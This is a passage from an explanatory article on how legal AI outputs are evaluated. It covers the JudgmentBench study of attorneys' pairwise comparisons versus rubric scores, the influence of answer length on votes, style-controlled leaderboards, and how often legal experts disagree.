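Salinas and colleagues knew which answers the professors preferred, but they had no independent evidence that those answers were better. For JudgmentBench, on which Nyarko also worked, Yang and colleagues designed legal documents to differ in quality. Attorneys compared some in pairs and scored others with a rubric, and the researchers checked which method came closer to the intended order. They released the study in May 2026 and had added several analyses by November.

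### BigLaw Bench's tasks and rubrics

The study uses 30 of the 100 tasks in BigLaw Bench. A team at Harvey built it in 2024 from time entries, the short descriptions of work that lawyers write when they bill clients. The team turned each entry into a request, usually with documents attached. Of the 30 tasks, 16 concern business transactions and 14 litigation. One task is to write an email explaining what a client may not do between signing a deal and closing it. Another is to chart every harm a witness described in a deposition (sworn testimony given before trial).

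Under each task's rubric, an answer's score is

$$\text{answer score} = \frac{\text{points earned} - \text{points deducted}}{\text{positive points available}}.$$

If an answer earns 15 of 20 available points and loses 3 for irrelevant material, it scores 60%. Harvey interprets this as the share of a lawyer-quality document that the model has completed. The rubrics for the 30 tasks have between 2 and 26 criteria, with an average of 13. Some criteria are very specific, such as those for a task on a deposition transcript, where an answer earns points by mentioning particular phrases from the transcript.

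### Why the researchers built quality in by prompting

To test a method of judging documents, researchers need some documents whose order of quality they already know. Court decisions don't reliably show that order, because a good brief can lose on bad facts. Yang and colleagues considered collecting work from lawyers with different amounts of experience, but this would have taken a lot of expert time. Someone would also have had to check that the senior lawyers' work was better, which requires the kind of measurement the study was meant to test.

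The researchers used prompts to vary the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer, and within each task the request, document passages and formatting rules stayed the same. Only a quality profile changed, with analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position and nuance all set to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". They generated 50 versions at each level of each task, 4,500 documents in total, so that the results would not depend on a single lucky or unlucky draft.

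A partner at a large law firm told the researchers that the differences between the answers looked plausible. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good answer to the intermediate one in 67. Other versions of this check reached 90% agreement, but the researchers kept a more ambiguous set-up so that the comparisons would not be too easy.

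These checks suggest that the levels differ on average, but they do not establish that every "excellent" draft is better than every "good" one. The study counts an attorney's choice as correct if it matches the order the prompts were meant to produce, so an attorney who rightly preferred an unusually strong "good" draft to an "excellent" one would be counted as wrong.

### How the attorneys judged the answers

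The 51 attorneys received the tasks in random order and alternated between methods. On a comparison task, an attorney saw one answer from each level and had to pick the better one in each of the three pairs. The instructions told attorneys to go with a slight preference "even if it feels like a coin toss". On a rubric task, the attorney scored the three answers one at a time. No attorney judged the same task by both methods, so earlier scoring of the same answers could not influence anyone's comparisons. Attorneys could skip tasks outside their field but could not use this to avoid a method they disliked.

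This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments, covering 2,274 different answers. Eleven of the attorneys worked at two large US firms and took part through the firms' pro bono programmes. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the study, recruited and paid the other 40. Their experience ranged from 3 to 35 years, with a median of 10.

Yang and colleagues valued the attorneys' 242 hours at $48,500, counting firm attorneys at $1,000 an hour and Snorkel's at $125. Those figures imply that the firm attorneys supplied only about 21 of those hours, so the results mostly reflect the judgments of Snorkel's recruits.

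### The main results

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Pairs of levels in the right order after pooling | 82 of 90 | 51 of 90 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

To calculate the rank correlation, the researchers first combined all the attorneys' judgments on each task. They averaged the rubric scores at each quality level, and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the pairwise votes. Each method then gave an order of the three levels, which they compared with the intended order using Spearman's rank correlation. With three levels and no ties, it is

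$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{4},$$

where d is the difference between a level's intended rank and its recovered rank. The correct order scores 1. Swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1. Random orders average zero. An average of 0.908 over 30 tasks therefore means that the comparisons usually produced exactly the intended order. The rubrics' 0.150 is only a little better than shuffling the levels.

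The individual figures are not pooled. For comparisons, 66.9% is the share of votes that went to the answer from the higher level. For rubrics, the researchers took the three scores one attorney gave on a task and checked, for each pair, whether the answer from the higher level scored higher, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 50% on either measure. Comparisons still did better, but the contrast is much weaker than 0.908 against 0.150.

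Comparisons took attorneys less time than rubric scores, even though each comparison involved two documents. Some of the saving comes from the study's design, since each answer appears in two of a task's three pairs and is already familiar the second time. But the median of about two minutes is very little time for two legal documents, and Yang and colleagues accept that attorneys may have relied on shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer. Among the faster half of the study's evaluations, 64.9% of pairwise choices matched the intended order, compared with 70.8% among the slower half. At $125 an hour, a median comparison costs $4 and a median rubric score about $10.

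### How pooling turns modest accuracy into a nearly correct order

Attorneys departed from the intended order in a third of their votes, yet the pooled order was nearly always right because each task had many voters. The 30 tasks have 90 pairs of levels in total, so the 1,530 votes average 17 per pair, each from a different attorney.

Suppose every vote has a 66.9% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least nine of the 17 votes are:

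$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\, 0.669^k \, 0.331^{17-k} \approx 0.93.$$

The study's result was close to this, with 82 of the 90 pairs (91%) in the right order after pooling. The table shows how the chance of a correct majority changes with the number of votes and the accuracy of each vote.

| Independent votes | Each vote right 66.9% of the time | Each vote right 54.2% of the time | Each vote right 45% of the time |
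|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 54% | 45% |
| 5 | 79% | 58% | 41% |
| 17 | 93% | 64% | 34% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% | 16% |

Yang pointed out in a June 2026 talk that, with enough votes, even attorneys who were right only 51% of the time would produce the correct order, a rank correlation of 1. At that accuracy, it would take about 5,500 independent votes per pair to match the 93% that 17 votes give here.

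The rank correlation of 0.908 therefore describes a panel of about 17 attorneys, and a smaller panel with the same skill would have scored lower. For example, the study's least experienced attorneys, those with three years of practice or less, matched the intended order in 74.6% of their comparisons, the highest share of any group, but their rank correlation was just 0.571. There were only three of them, so most tasks had one vote per pair or none. For a firm that asks one partner to compare two memos, the 66.9% figure is more relevant than the rank correlation.

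### Why pooling cannot remove a shared bias

The calculation assumes that attorneys make different mistakes, which cancel out. If most of them make the same mistake, adding votes makes the majority less likely to be right. Suppose that on one task attorneys choose the better answer only 45% of the time because the other answer states a confident conclusion that the documents do not support. The majority of 17 votes is then right 34% of the time, and the majority of 101 votes only 16% (last column of the table). With a thousand votes, the wrong answer would almost certainly win, and the narrow margin of error would make the result look very reliable.

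Length is the obvious candidate for such a bias in JudgmentBench. The "excellent" answers were nearly always longer, and in a follow-up the attorneys' preference for them depended largely on that extra length.

Seeing two answers side by side may also make irrelevant differences more noticeable. The best evidence comes from AI judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges then changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately. In another test, using answers that followed the instructions equally well, judges gave identical scores at least 84% of the time when scoring separately, but called a tie in at most 7% of direct comparisons. People may react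 differently, but the JudgmentBench attorneys could not record a tie, so a small difference in style could decide a vote between two answers of equal substance.

Rubric scores also share a source of error, the rubric itself. Suppose excellent answers to a task would average 14.2 points over many attorneys and good answers 14.0, while individual scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. With 17 scores for each level, the excellent answers would have the higher average only about 56% of the time. Thousands of scores would fix that. But if the rubric gives excellent answers a lower average, perhaps because they attract more deductions, collecting more scores would make the wrong order more likely.

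### How certain the difference is

Because each attorney cast many votes, Yang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data. In each of 2,000 rounds, they drew 51 attorneys at random with replacement from the original 51, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then resampled each drawn attorney's completed tasks in the same way, keeping the three judgments on a task together, and recalculated the results for both methods.

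The spread of the 2,000 results gives the margin of error. Comparisons beat rubric scores by 12.7 percentage points in individual accuracy, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 18.6, and by 0.758 in rank correlation, with an interval from 0.494 to 1.021. Both intervals are well above zero, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to which attorneys happened to take part.

If all the votes were independent, the 95% interval around 66.9% would run from about 64.5% to 69.3%. A bootstrap that resamples attorneys, keeping each attorney's votes together, gives an interval of 62.2% to 71.5%. This is nearly twice as wide, and about as wide as 390 independent votes would give.

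However, the procedure keeps the same 30 tasks, so its intervals show how the results might vary with other attorneys doing the same work. They are much less informative about how comparisons and rubrics would perform on other legal tasks.

### Why the rubrics did poorly

For each criterion that awards points, the researchers compared the scores of answers from different quality levels. About three quarters of these comparisons were ties. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones 14.1% of the time, the same number 75.4% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. Between neighbouring levels, the split between higher and lower scores for the better answer was even closer to equal.

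This is the expected result if all three answers usually contained the facts the rubric requires, which is plausible because the same capable model wrote them from the same passages. For example, a criterion that awards a point for stating a $10 million termination fee cannot distinguish between three memos that all state it, even if only one explains when the client would have to pay.

Two simpler explanations, that the rubrics were too easy or that deductions were the problem, do not fit the data. Rubrics that were too easy would have given most answers scores near the maximum, but the attorneys' scores were spread over the whole range. When the researchers removed the deductions, the share of tasks on which the rubrics ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones rose only from 57% to 63%, and the rubrics did no better at separating excellent answers from good ones.

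The rubrics may have measured something different from what the prompts varied. Yang and colleagues checked the 84 criteria in five rubrics and matched 80% of them to one of the six qualities in the prompts, mostly completeness. A rubric that mainly checks completeness will miss much of the difference between an answer that commits to a position and one that hedges. The rubrics did worst on transactional tasks, where their rank correlation was −0.094, compared with 0.429 on litigation. The transactional rubrics were also shorter, averaging 12 criteria compared with 15, and three had only two or three criteria.

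Yang and colleagues offer two broader explanations for the result. Choosing between two documents may be easier than scoring one, or legal quality may depend on things such as persuasive force, which experienced lawyers recognise but struggle to list in advance. The advantage of comparisons also appeared among inexperienced attorneys, which fits the first explanation somewhat better because they have less unspoken expertise to draw on. But the study used only one set of rubrics, so it cannot show that better rubrics would also have failed.

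Nagl (2026) presses this objection in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers. Nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers, and the study's answers differed in all six qualities at once. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics capture that well. Nagl also describes studies where rubrics worked well. On a German mock exam, graders' marks differed by about 2.9 points with a marking scheme and about 5.3 points without one. On four American law-school finals, GPT-5's grades closely tracked the professors' when it had their rubrics, and having it compare pairs of scripts with the same rubric did not improve the results.

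A study from another field suggests that comparisons have some advantage of their own, but a smaller one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 art experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by both methods, rating each painting from 1 to 5 and choosing between pairs. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 when based on comparisons and 0.697 when based on ratings. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. The ratings did not use a detailed rubric, and agreement between experts does not prove that they were right. Still, the same people judged the same paintings, so differences between raters or materials cannot explain the gap.

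Comparisons are probably a better way to order similar documents, and JudgmentBench's rubrics were probably also poorly suited to telling the three levels apart.

### What rubrics still offer

A rubric score comes with reasons that someone else can check. If a memo loses points for missing a filing deadline, a second lawyer can look for the deadline in the memo. According to Nagl, a preference alone provides no reasons or feedback, and no grade that stays the same when the competing answers change. Nagl concludes that comparison suits leaderboards better than exams.

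Developers also need to know how a model fails. Harvey describes a BigLaw Bench task in which a model must sort out-of-court statements that US federal courts can admit as evidence into two groups: those that do not count as hearsay, and those that do but fall under an exception. Early models mixed up the groups or reversed them. That failure led Harvey's researchers to ask which other rules of evidence and procedure the models had learned badly. They would not have found the problem from a lost comparison unless the attorney had explained the vote.

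Harvey has continued to develop rubrics. In May 2026, the same month JudgmentBench appeared, it released a successor to BigLaw Bench for AI agents that do long legal tasks. The new benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks and more than 75,000 expert-written criteria, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). That is about 60 criteria per task, nearly five times as many as in the JudgmentBench rubrics. More criteria might better distinguish excellent answers from good ones, but not if most of them again check for facts that every strong model includes.

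Yang advised law firms choosing between vendors to collect their own lawyers' preferences instead of scoring outputs against a predefined playbook. This is sensible advice for ranking the products, but a firm still needs a fixed standard to judge whether the winner is good enough. The art study suggests a way to combine the two. Zhao and colleagues fixed the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, then used comparisons to determine the order. A law firm could similarly include a few memos that its partners had already judged fit to send to a client, and see which products' memos its lawyers prefer to these.

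### Attorneys with 20 or more years of practice

Comparisons did better than rubrics in every experience group, but the advantage was smallest among the most senior attorneys. The table gives the share of individual judgments that matched the intended order.

| Years of practice | Attorneys | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
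| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

In the June talk, Yang suggested that the weaker result for senior lawyers was probably due to sample size, which affects the rank correlation, and said that individual accuracy was much more uniform. The figures in the November version give this only limited support. Individual accuracy does not depend on the number of voters in the same way, yet it still falls from about 74% among attorneys with less than eight years of practice to 56% among those with at least 20.

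Chance may explain much of the drop. The most senior group cast roughly 240 pairwise votes, so the 95% interval around 55.7% would run from about 49% to 62% even if the votes were independent. The group also had only seven people, so two or three with unusual tastes could change the figure considerably.

But the pattern may be real, and there are two possible explanations if it is. Senior attorneys may have judged less carefully, or their standard for an excellent answer may have differed from the one in the prompts. For instance, a partner with 25 years of practice would often rather have a shorter memo. The study scores both as errors. This matters for anyone recruiting a panel, because Ranjan and Ma wanted senior practitioners to vote, and in JudgmentBench senior attorneys' choices followed the intended order least.

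### How far the findings extend

All the tasks come from the commercial practice of large US firms, and the attorneys judged them by American conventions. The set excludes criminal, family and immigration law, as well as work done through conversation, such as taking a deposition or negotiating a deal. Harvey now describes BigLaw Bench as a test of short-horizon reasoning, in which a model reads a document and answers a question or analyses an argument. Attorneys may find it harder to compare the results of a week's work on a merger, which could fill several folders.

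The way the researchers created the quality levels is a more serious limitation for ranking legal AI systems. The attorneys ranked answers from three settings of a single model. These answers all followed the same template and were meant to be better or worse in every respect. With products from rival companies, one may analyse a contract more deeply while another quotes its wording more accurately, so attorneys have to decide which matters more. Yang and colleagues tested answers with mixed strengths like these, using GPT-5.4 rather than attorneys as the judge. Its comparisons matched the intended order 58% of the time and its rubric scores 45%, a gap similar to the one for neighbouring levels in the original design.

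## Whether attorneys prefer the better answer or the longer one

In JudgmentBench, the answer meant to be better had more words in 99.3% of the pairs that attorneys compared. The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones and 1.4 times as long as the good ones. Always picking the longer answer would therefore have matched the intended order far more often than the attorneys did, at 66.9%. The attorneys were clearly doing more than comparing lengths, but their preference for the excellent answers could still have been partly a preference for length.

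The prompts for all three quality levels included the same instructions to be concise and not to use a paragraph where a sentence would do, and none directly called for longer answers. The extra words in the excellent answers probably added at least some analysis.

### Making the weaker answer longer

Yang and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment that reversed the lengths. They took pairs that attorneys had already judged, kept the excellent answer, and had the same model rewrite the good or intermediate one to a target length of

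$$T = 2w_E - w_B,$$

where $w_E$ is the number of words in the excellent answer and $w_B$ the number in the original weaker one. If the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the intermediate one 700, the new intermediate answer would have about 2,100. It would then be 700 words longer than the excellent answer instead of 700 words shorter. The prompt still asked for intermediate or good quality, and the only addition was the requested word count. The researchers used the first complete answer that came within 5% of the target and was longer than the excellent one.

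Twelve of the original attorneys judged 300 of these new pairs. The table shows how often they chose the excellent answer before and after the reversal.

| Excellent answer compared with | Pairs | Before | After | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

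Reversing the lengths clearly reduced the excellent answers' share of the votes, but whether the attorneys then preferred the weaker answers is less certain. If the 300 votes were independent, the 95% interval around the excellent answers' 43.7% share would run from about 38% to 49%. But the votes came from only 12 people, and the published interval for the overall drop is about twice as wide as it would be if the votes were independent. The true share after the reversal could easily be 50%.

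### Separating length from everything else

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model. Let L be the advantage an answer gets from being longer, and Q the excellent answer's advantage from everything else. Before the reversal, both favour the excellent answer. Afterwards, length counts against it:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

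Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2L, so L is half the drop from 70.3% to 43.7%, or 13.3 percentage points. Averaging the two equations gives 0.5 + Q = 57.0%, so Q is 7.0 points. Length is therefore associated with about two thirds of the excellent answers' original 20.3-point advantage over 50%, and the model predicts that attorneys would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers were the same length.

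The same results would arise if attorneys chose the longer answer regardless of quality in about 27% of comparisons, chose the excellent answer regardless of length in 14%, and chose at random in the rest. Attorneys presumably weigh length and quality together, but these percentages indicate roughly how large each effect is.

The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 points for Q. Length could therefore account for nearly all of the original advantage or for less than half of it. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they do not allow for similarities between votes on the same task.

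The model also assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. The experiment reversed the difference in word count, but the ratio changed. In the example above, the excellent answer was originally twice as long as the intermediate one, while the new intermediate answer is only one and a half times as long as the excellent one. If attorneys respond to the ratio, the reversal was weaker than the original difference, and the model underestimates the effect of length. For pairs with those ratios, length would account for about 20 of the 24 points by which attorneys originally favoured excellent answers over intermediate ones, rather than the 16 the model estimates.

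A more basic problem is that the rewriting may have changed the quality of the answers. A model expanding a 700-word answer to 2,100 words might add an exception to a rule, which would make the answer more useful, or it might repeat itself. If the rewriting improved the weaker answers enough to reduce the excellent answers' advantage by 10 points, the true effect of length would be 8.3 points and the original effect of everything else would be 12.0. If it made the weaker answers worse by the same amount, the figures would be 18.3 and 2.0.

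For this reason, Yang and colleagues call L "length-associated" and do not treat it as a measure of bias. A lawyer casts the same vote whether she prefers the longer of two memos because it covers an edge case, which is good judgment, or because long memos look thorough, which is not. The experiment does show that a longer answer written to a lower standard was enough to remove the attorneys' preference for "excellent" answers.

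### The size of the gap and other surface features

If attorneys simply preferred longer answers, their preferences should have been stronger when the two answers differed more in length. Yang and colleagues divided the original comparisons into four equal groups by the difference in word count. Attorneys chose the higher-quality answer 64.0% of the time in the group with the smallest differences (3 to 337 words), 67.1% and 70.7% in the next two groups, and 65.7% in the group with the largest differences (962 to 3,171 words). Each figure has a margin of error of about five points even if the votes are independent, and there was no clear trend in a statistical test.

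The researchers suggest that attorneys may respond to which answer is longer more than to how much longer it is. If so, the symmetry assumption would be more plausible, because the change in proportions would no longer matter. But the groups mix different kinds of document. An extra 300 words could double a short email and go unnoticed in a long deposition chart, so these figures could hide a real effect of proportional length.

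Yang and colleagues also tried to predict the attorneys' votes without using the meaning of the answers. The only inputs to their statistical model were differences in word count, sentence length, word length, two readability scores, and the numbers of headings and list items. They trained it on some tasks and tested it on others, where it achieved an AUC of 0.67.

AUC, or "area under the curve," measures how well a model's scores separate two groups. Here the model scores each pair of answers by how likely the attorney is to choose the first. Suppose it gives scores of 0.8 and 0.6 to two pairs in which the attorney chose the first answer, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two in which the attorney chose the second. A score from the first group is higher in three of the four possible comparisons between the groups, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

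The AUC of 0.67 adds very little independent evidence that attorneys vote on appearances. Always predicting a vote for the longer answer would give about the same AUC, because the longer answer was almost always the higher-quality one and attorneys chose that one two thirds of the time. A model given the word counts is effectively given the quality levels too. The same features predicted the votes of the AI judge GPT-5.4 less well (AUC 0.57) and those of its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, better (0.75).

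### How style control adjusts a ranking

Rewriting answers and collecting new votes is expensive. A leaderboard can instead try to estimate the effect of length from the votes it already has. This is called style control, and it adds the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma z, \qquad z \propto \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}.$$

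Each θ is the logarithm of a system's strength, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. Dividing by the combined length makes answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) count as nearly equal in length, and answers of 20 and 40 as very different. Similar terms can cover formatting. The adjusted ranking uses only the θs, so it predicts which system would win if the two answers had the same style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran at the time.

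Suppose lawyers compare systems A and B on 200 tasks. On 160 of them A's answer is longer, and A wins 96, or 60%. On the other 40, B's answer is longer by the same proportion, and A wins 12, or 30%. Overall, A wins 54% of the votes, which gives it a lead of about 28 Elo points.

A's odds of winning are 1.5 when its answer is longer and about 0.43 when it is shorter. At equal length, the model puts A's odds halfway between these on a logarithmic scale:

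$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.43} \approx 0.80.$$

At those odds, A would win only 44.5% of votes. B leads the adjusted ranking by about 38 points, even though the lawyers' votes are the same.

The adjustment depends heavily on the 40 tasks where the usually longer system gave the shorter answer. Such cases were rare in JudgmentBench, where only about 11 of the 1,530 original votes involved a higher-quality answer that wasn't longer. With those votes alone, style control could not have separated length from quality without strong assumptions about how the effect of length grows, but it can with the follow-up votes included. Putting the two overall win rates, 70.3% and 43.7%, into the formula gives 57.5% at equal length, almost the same as the result of the researchers' simpler calculation.

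On Chatbot Arena, LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length and no more than 0.031 for any formatting feature. If the length coefficient applies to a difference of one standard deviation, the longer answer would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal systems. Adjusting for both length and formatting moved the model Grok-2-mini from sixth place to eighteenth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. The adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

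A legal leaderboard would need to estimate its own coefficient, because the effect of style varies with the kind of work. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for ranking search tools, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. Legal research is arguably closer to search than to casual chat. A small site would also struggle to get a precise estimate. From 795 first-stage votes, *RSI Arena* estimated a length coefficient of 0.169, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.370, so it is unclear whether length helped.

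### Length and expert voters in other fields

The Stanford contracts professors favoured longer answers even under tight word limits, and clinicians tended to do the same in a much larger study. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 blinded votes from more than 736 clinicians. For 5,168 of the comparisons, they tested how well different features explained the votes, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, slightly higher than accuracy and harmlessness at 0.551.

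Elhassan and colleagues call the first group surface features, but that label is doubtful for clarity and completeness, which the clinicians themselves rated. A medical answer is worse if it leaves out a drug interaction, and so is a legal answer that leaves out a filing deadline. The two groups of features also overlap a great deal, since all the features together scored only 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate scores. Clinicians chose the answer they had rated less accurate in just 2.1% of comparisons.

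*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) provides better evidence of misplaced preferences. In the study, crowd workers, experts and AI models judged machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A reader can easily see that an answer is short, but has to know or check the facts to notice an error. Attorneys comparing memos on an unfamiliar statute face much the same problem.

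### What style control can wrongly remove

The main objection to style control is that it can penalise a system for being thorough. In the example of A and B, A's longer answers may have won because they included an exception that B's left out. The model would attribute those wins to length, and A would lose credit for good legal work. LMSYS acknowledged from the start that explaining the steps of an argument can make an answer both longer and better. Arena's *sentiment control*, which extends the method to emotional tone, comes with a similar warning that a positive tone may also go with better answers.

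In the largest recent test of the method, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) adjusted rankings for formatting, length and language together. They used about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where the public compares chatbots. The adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, including one that fell by 48. The researchers then compared the rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured capability better.

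These large movements came from small effects on individual votes. An answer one standard deviation longer had about 8% better odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to about 52%. But many models are close together in the ranking, and each tends to write in a consistent style, so a small adjustment can move a model past many others.

The estimates also depend on which features the model includes. In the French data, heavier use of bold text went with 27% better odds when bold was the only style feature in the model. This fell to 19% when the model included other formatting, and to 11% once the researchers added length and language. Longer answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, so it is hard to tell clearly from the votes which of these features readers liked.

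Adding measures of content could make the adjustment fairer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) does something similar with votes from SciArena, a site where researchers compare AI models' answers to questions about scientific literature. Its statistical model includes each answer's length and content, and the number, age and diversity of its citations. A legal version could record how many of the relevant issues or authorities each answer covers. The model could then credit an extra case separately from the words needed to discuss it, though someone would have to check that the case was relevant.

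Style control in its usual form also assumes that extra length always shifts votes in the same direction. Harvey's results suggest otherwise, since its lawyers often admired the long reports of Deep Research models but usually voted against them. If lawyers prefer 900 words to both 500 and 5,000, a single length coefficient cannot describe their preferences, and the adjustment might reward a system for writing too much.

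### Matching the answers before the vote

Evaluators can avoid some of these assumptions by making the answers similar in format or length before anyone votes. For *SciArena* (2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues told the competing models to write plain text without bold type or bullet points, then had another model make the formatting consistent. The Stanford study of law professors set word limits. Evaluators then don't have to guess how people would have voted if the answers had looked alike.

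Matching answers by length has drawbacks. A 700-word limit forces a system that would have written 1,400 words to leave things out, and a minimum length can force another to pad. Matching also hides how well each system judges how much to tell a client, which is part of legal skill and matters to buyers. A firm that tests products under a word limit may choose one whose normal answers are far too long for its lawyers to use.

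The clearest research design would include answers of each quality level at both lengths, such as excellent and intermediate memos of 700 and 1,400 words. Attorneys could then compare answers of different quality at the same length, which would test the 57% prediction directly. They could also compare short and long answers of the same intended quality. Researchers would still have to check what the model added or removed to reach each length.

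For a live leaderboard, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which is more useful than publishing either alone. The raw ranking reflects the answers as users would receive them, and if a system ranks much lower after adjustment, there is reason to look more closely at its writing. A law firm could have a lawyer go through a few of that system's longer answers and cross out everything the client does not need.

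## How often legal experts disagree about the better answer

Style control estimates what voters prefer on average, but two lawyers may still disagree about the same pair of answers. Harvey has not published how often its lawyers disagree, and OpenAI's agreement figure of 70.8% covers 44 occupations. The clearest measurement for legal writing comes from a study of whether AI models could help decide court cases.

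### Two law graduates and 180 pairs of arguments

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) examined how much an advocate's skill sways an AI model deciding a case. They chose 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides, and a larger set of models, including three of those four, acted as judges. To compare these AI judges with people, Suttle and Lillis gave two law graduates pairs of arguments that different models had written for the same side of the same case. The graduates chose the argument in each pair that they thought was more likely to persuade a judge.

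Comparing every two of the four models on both sides of 15 cases gave 180 pairs of arguments. Both graduates judged every pair and agreed on 100 of them, or 55.6%. The published kappa is 0.116, which implies that chance agreement was slightly below 50%. Two people tossing coins would agree on at least 100 of 180 pairs about 8% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the graduates shared a view of the individual arguments.

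The table shows how often each graduate chose each model's arguments.

| Model that wrote the argument | Graduate 1 | Graduate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.4% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 47.8% |

Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, but one ranked Claude second and the other ranked it last. Each percentage comes from 90 comparisons and has a margin of error of about ten points, so Graduate 2's order for the bottom three could easily be due to chance. Graduate 1's low opinion of Gemini is much harder to attribute to chance, and Graduate 2 did not share it.

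The graduates' shared preference for GPT-5.1 barely raises their rate of agreement. In the 90 pairs that included GPT-5.1, two people who independently chose it at the graduates' rates would agree 53% of the time (0.656 × 0.589 + 0.344 × 0.411). So two experts can agree about which system is best and still disagree about nearly half the pairs.

The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither graduate ranked it last. Suttle and Lillis infer that the AI judges respond to some features the graduates did not consider important. That may be right, but two other graduates might have agreed with the AI judges.

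Practising lawyers might also agree more often than these graduates did. The task was unusually hard because capable models wrote all the arguments, both arguments in a pair supported the same side, and the cases had divided experienced judges. Lawyers would probably find it easier to choose between two research memos if one missed the controlling statute.

### Attorneys who compared different drafts

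JudgmentBench used practising attorneys, and its agreement figures look similar. When two attorneys compared the same quality levels, such as excellent and good, on the same task, they favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. Each attorney's choice matched the majority choice of the others 66.2% of the time.

These figures describe the same votes. Agreement with the majority is higher than agreement between two attorneys because the choice of a majority of ten or more varies less than one attorney's vote. If the attorneys had all voted independently, each choosing the higher quality level at the overall rate of 66.9%, two of them would have agreed 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). Each would have matched the majority 66.9% of the time if the majority had always chosen the higher level. The actual figures are very close to these, so the attorneys' overall preference for the higher level,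 which was nearly always the longer answer too, is enough to explain them.

Neither figure measures how often attorneys agreed about the same two documents. Each attorney saw only one of the 50 versions at each level, so two attorneys had a 1 in 2,500 (50 × 50) chance of comparing the same pair. This happened with only three comparisons in the whole study.

As a result, the 55.3% is consistent with two different situations. Suppose the "excellent" draft is really better in two thirds of the pairs, and every attorney always spots the better draft. Two attorneys who read different drafts would then favour the same level 56% of the time, but they would always agree about identical documents. Alternatively, suppose the "excellent" draft is always better, but each attorney picks the other draft in a third of cases. Two attorneys would then favour the same level 56% of the time, whether they read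 different documents or identical ones.

In 206 cases, more than one attorney scored the same answer with a rubric, and their agreement was 0.442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate. For attorneys' choices between answers, they report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.133, but they warn against comparing it with the rubric figure because the attorneys had read different drafts. JudgmentBench therefore cannot show whether attorneys agree more when they compare answers or when they score them.

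With only five versions per level, the same number of votes would have included about 500 instances of two attorneys judging the same pair, but one odd draft would have had more influence on the results. The Stanford contracts professors did vote on identical pairs, and on most types of question they agreed only slightly more often than independent voters would have.

### Issue-spotting, exam grading and other legal tasks

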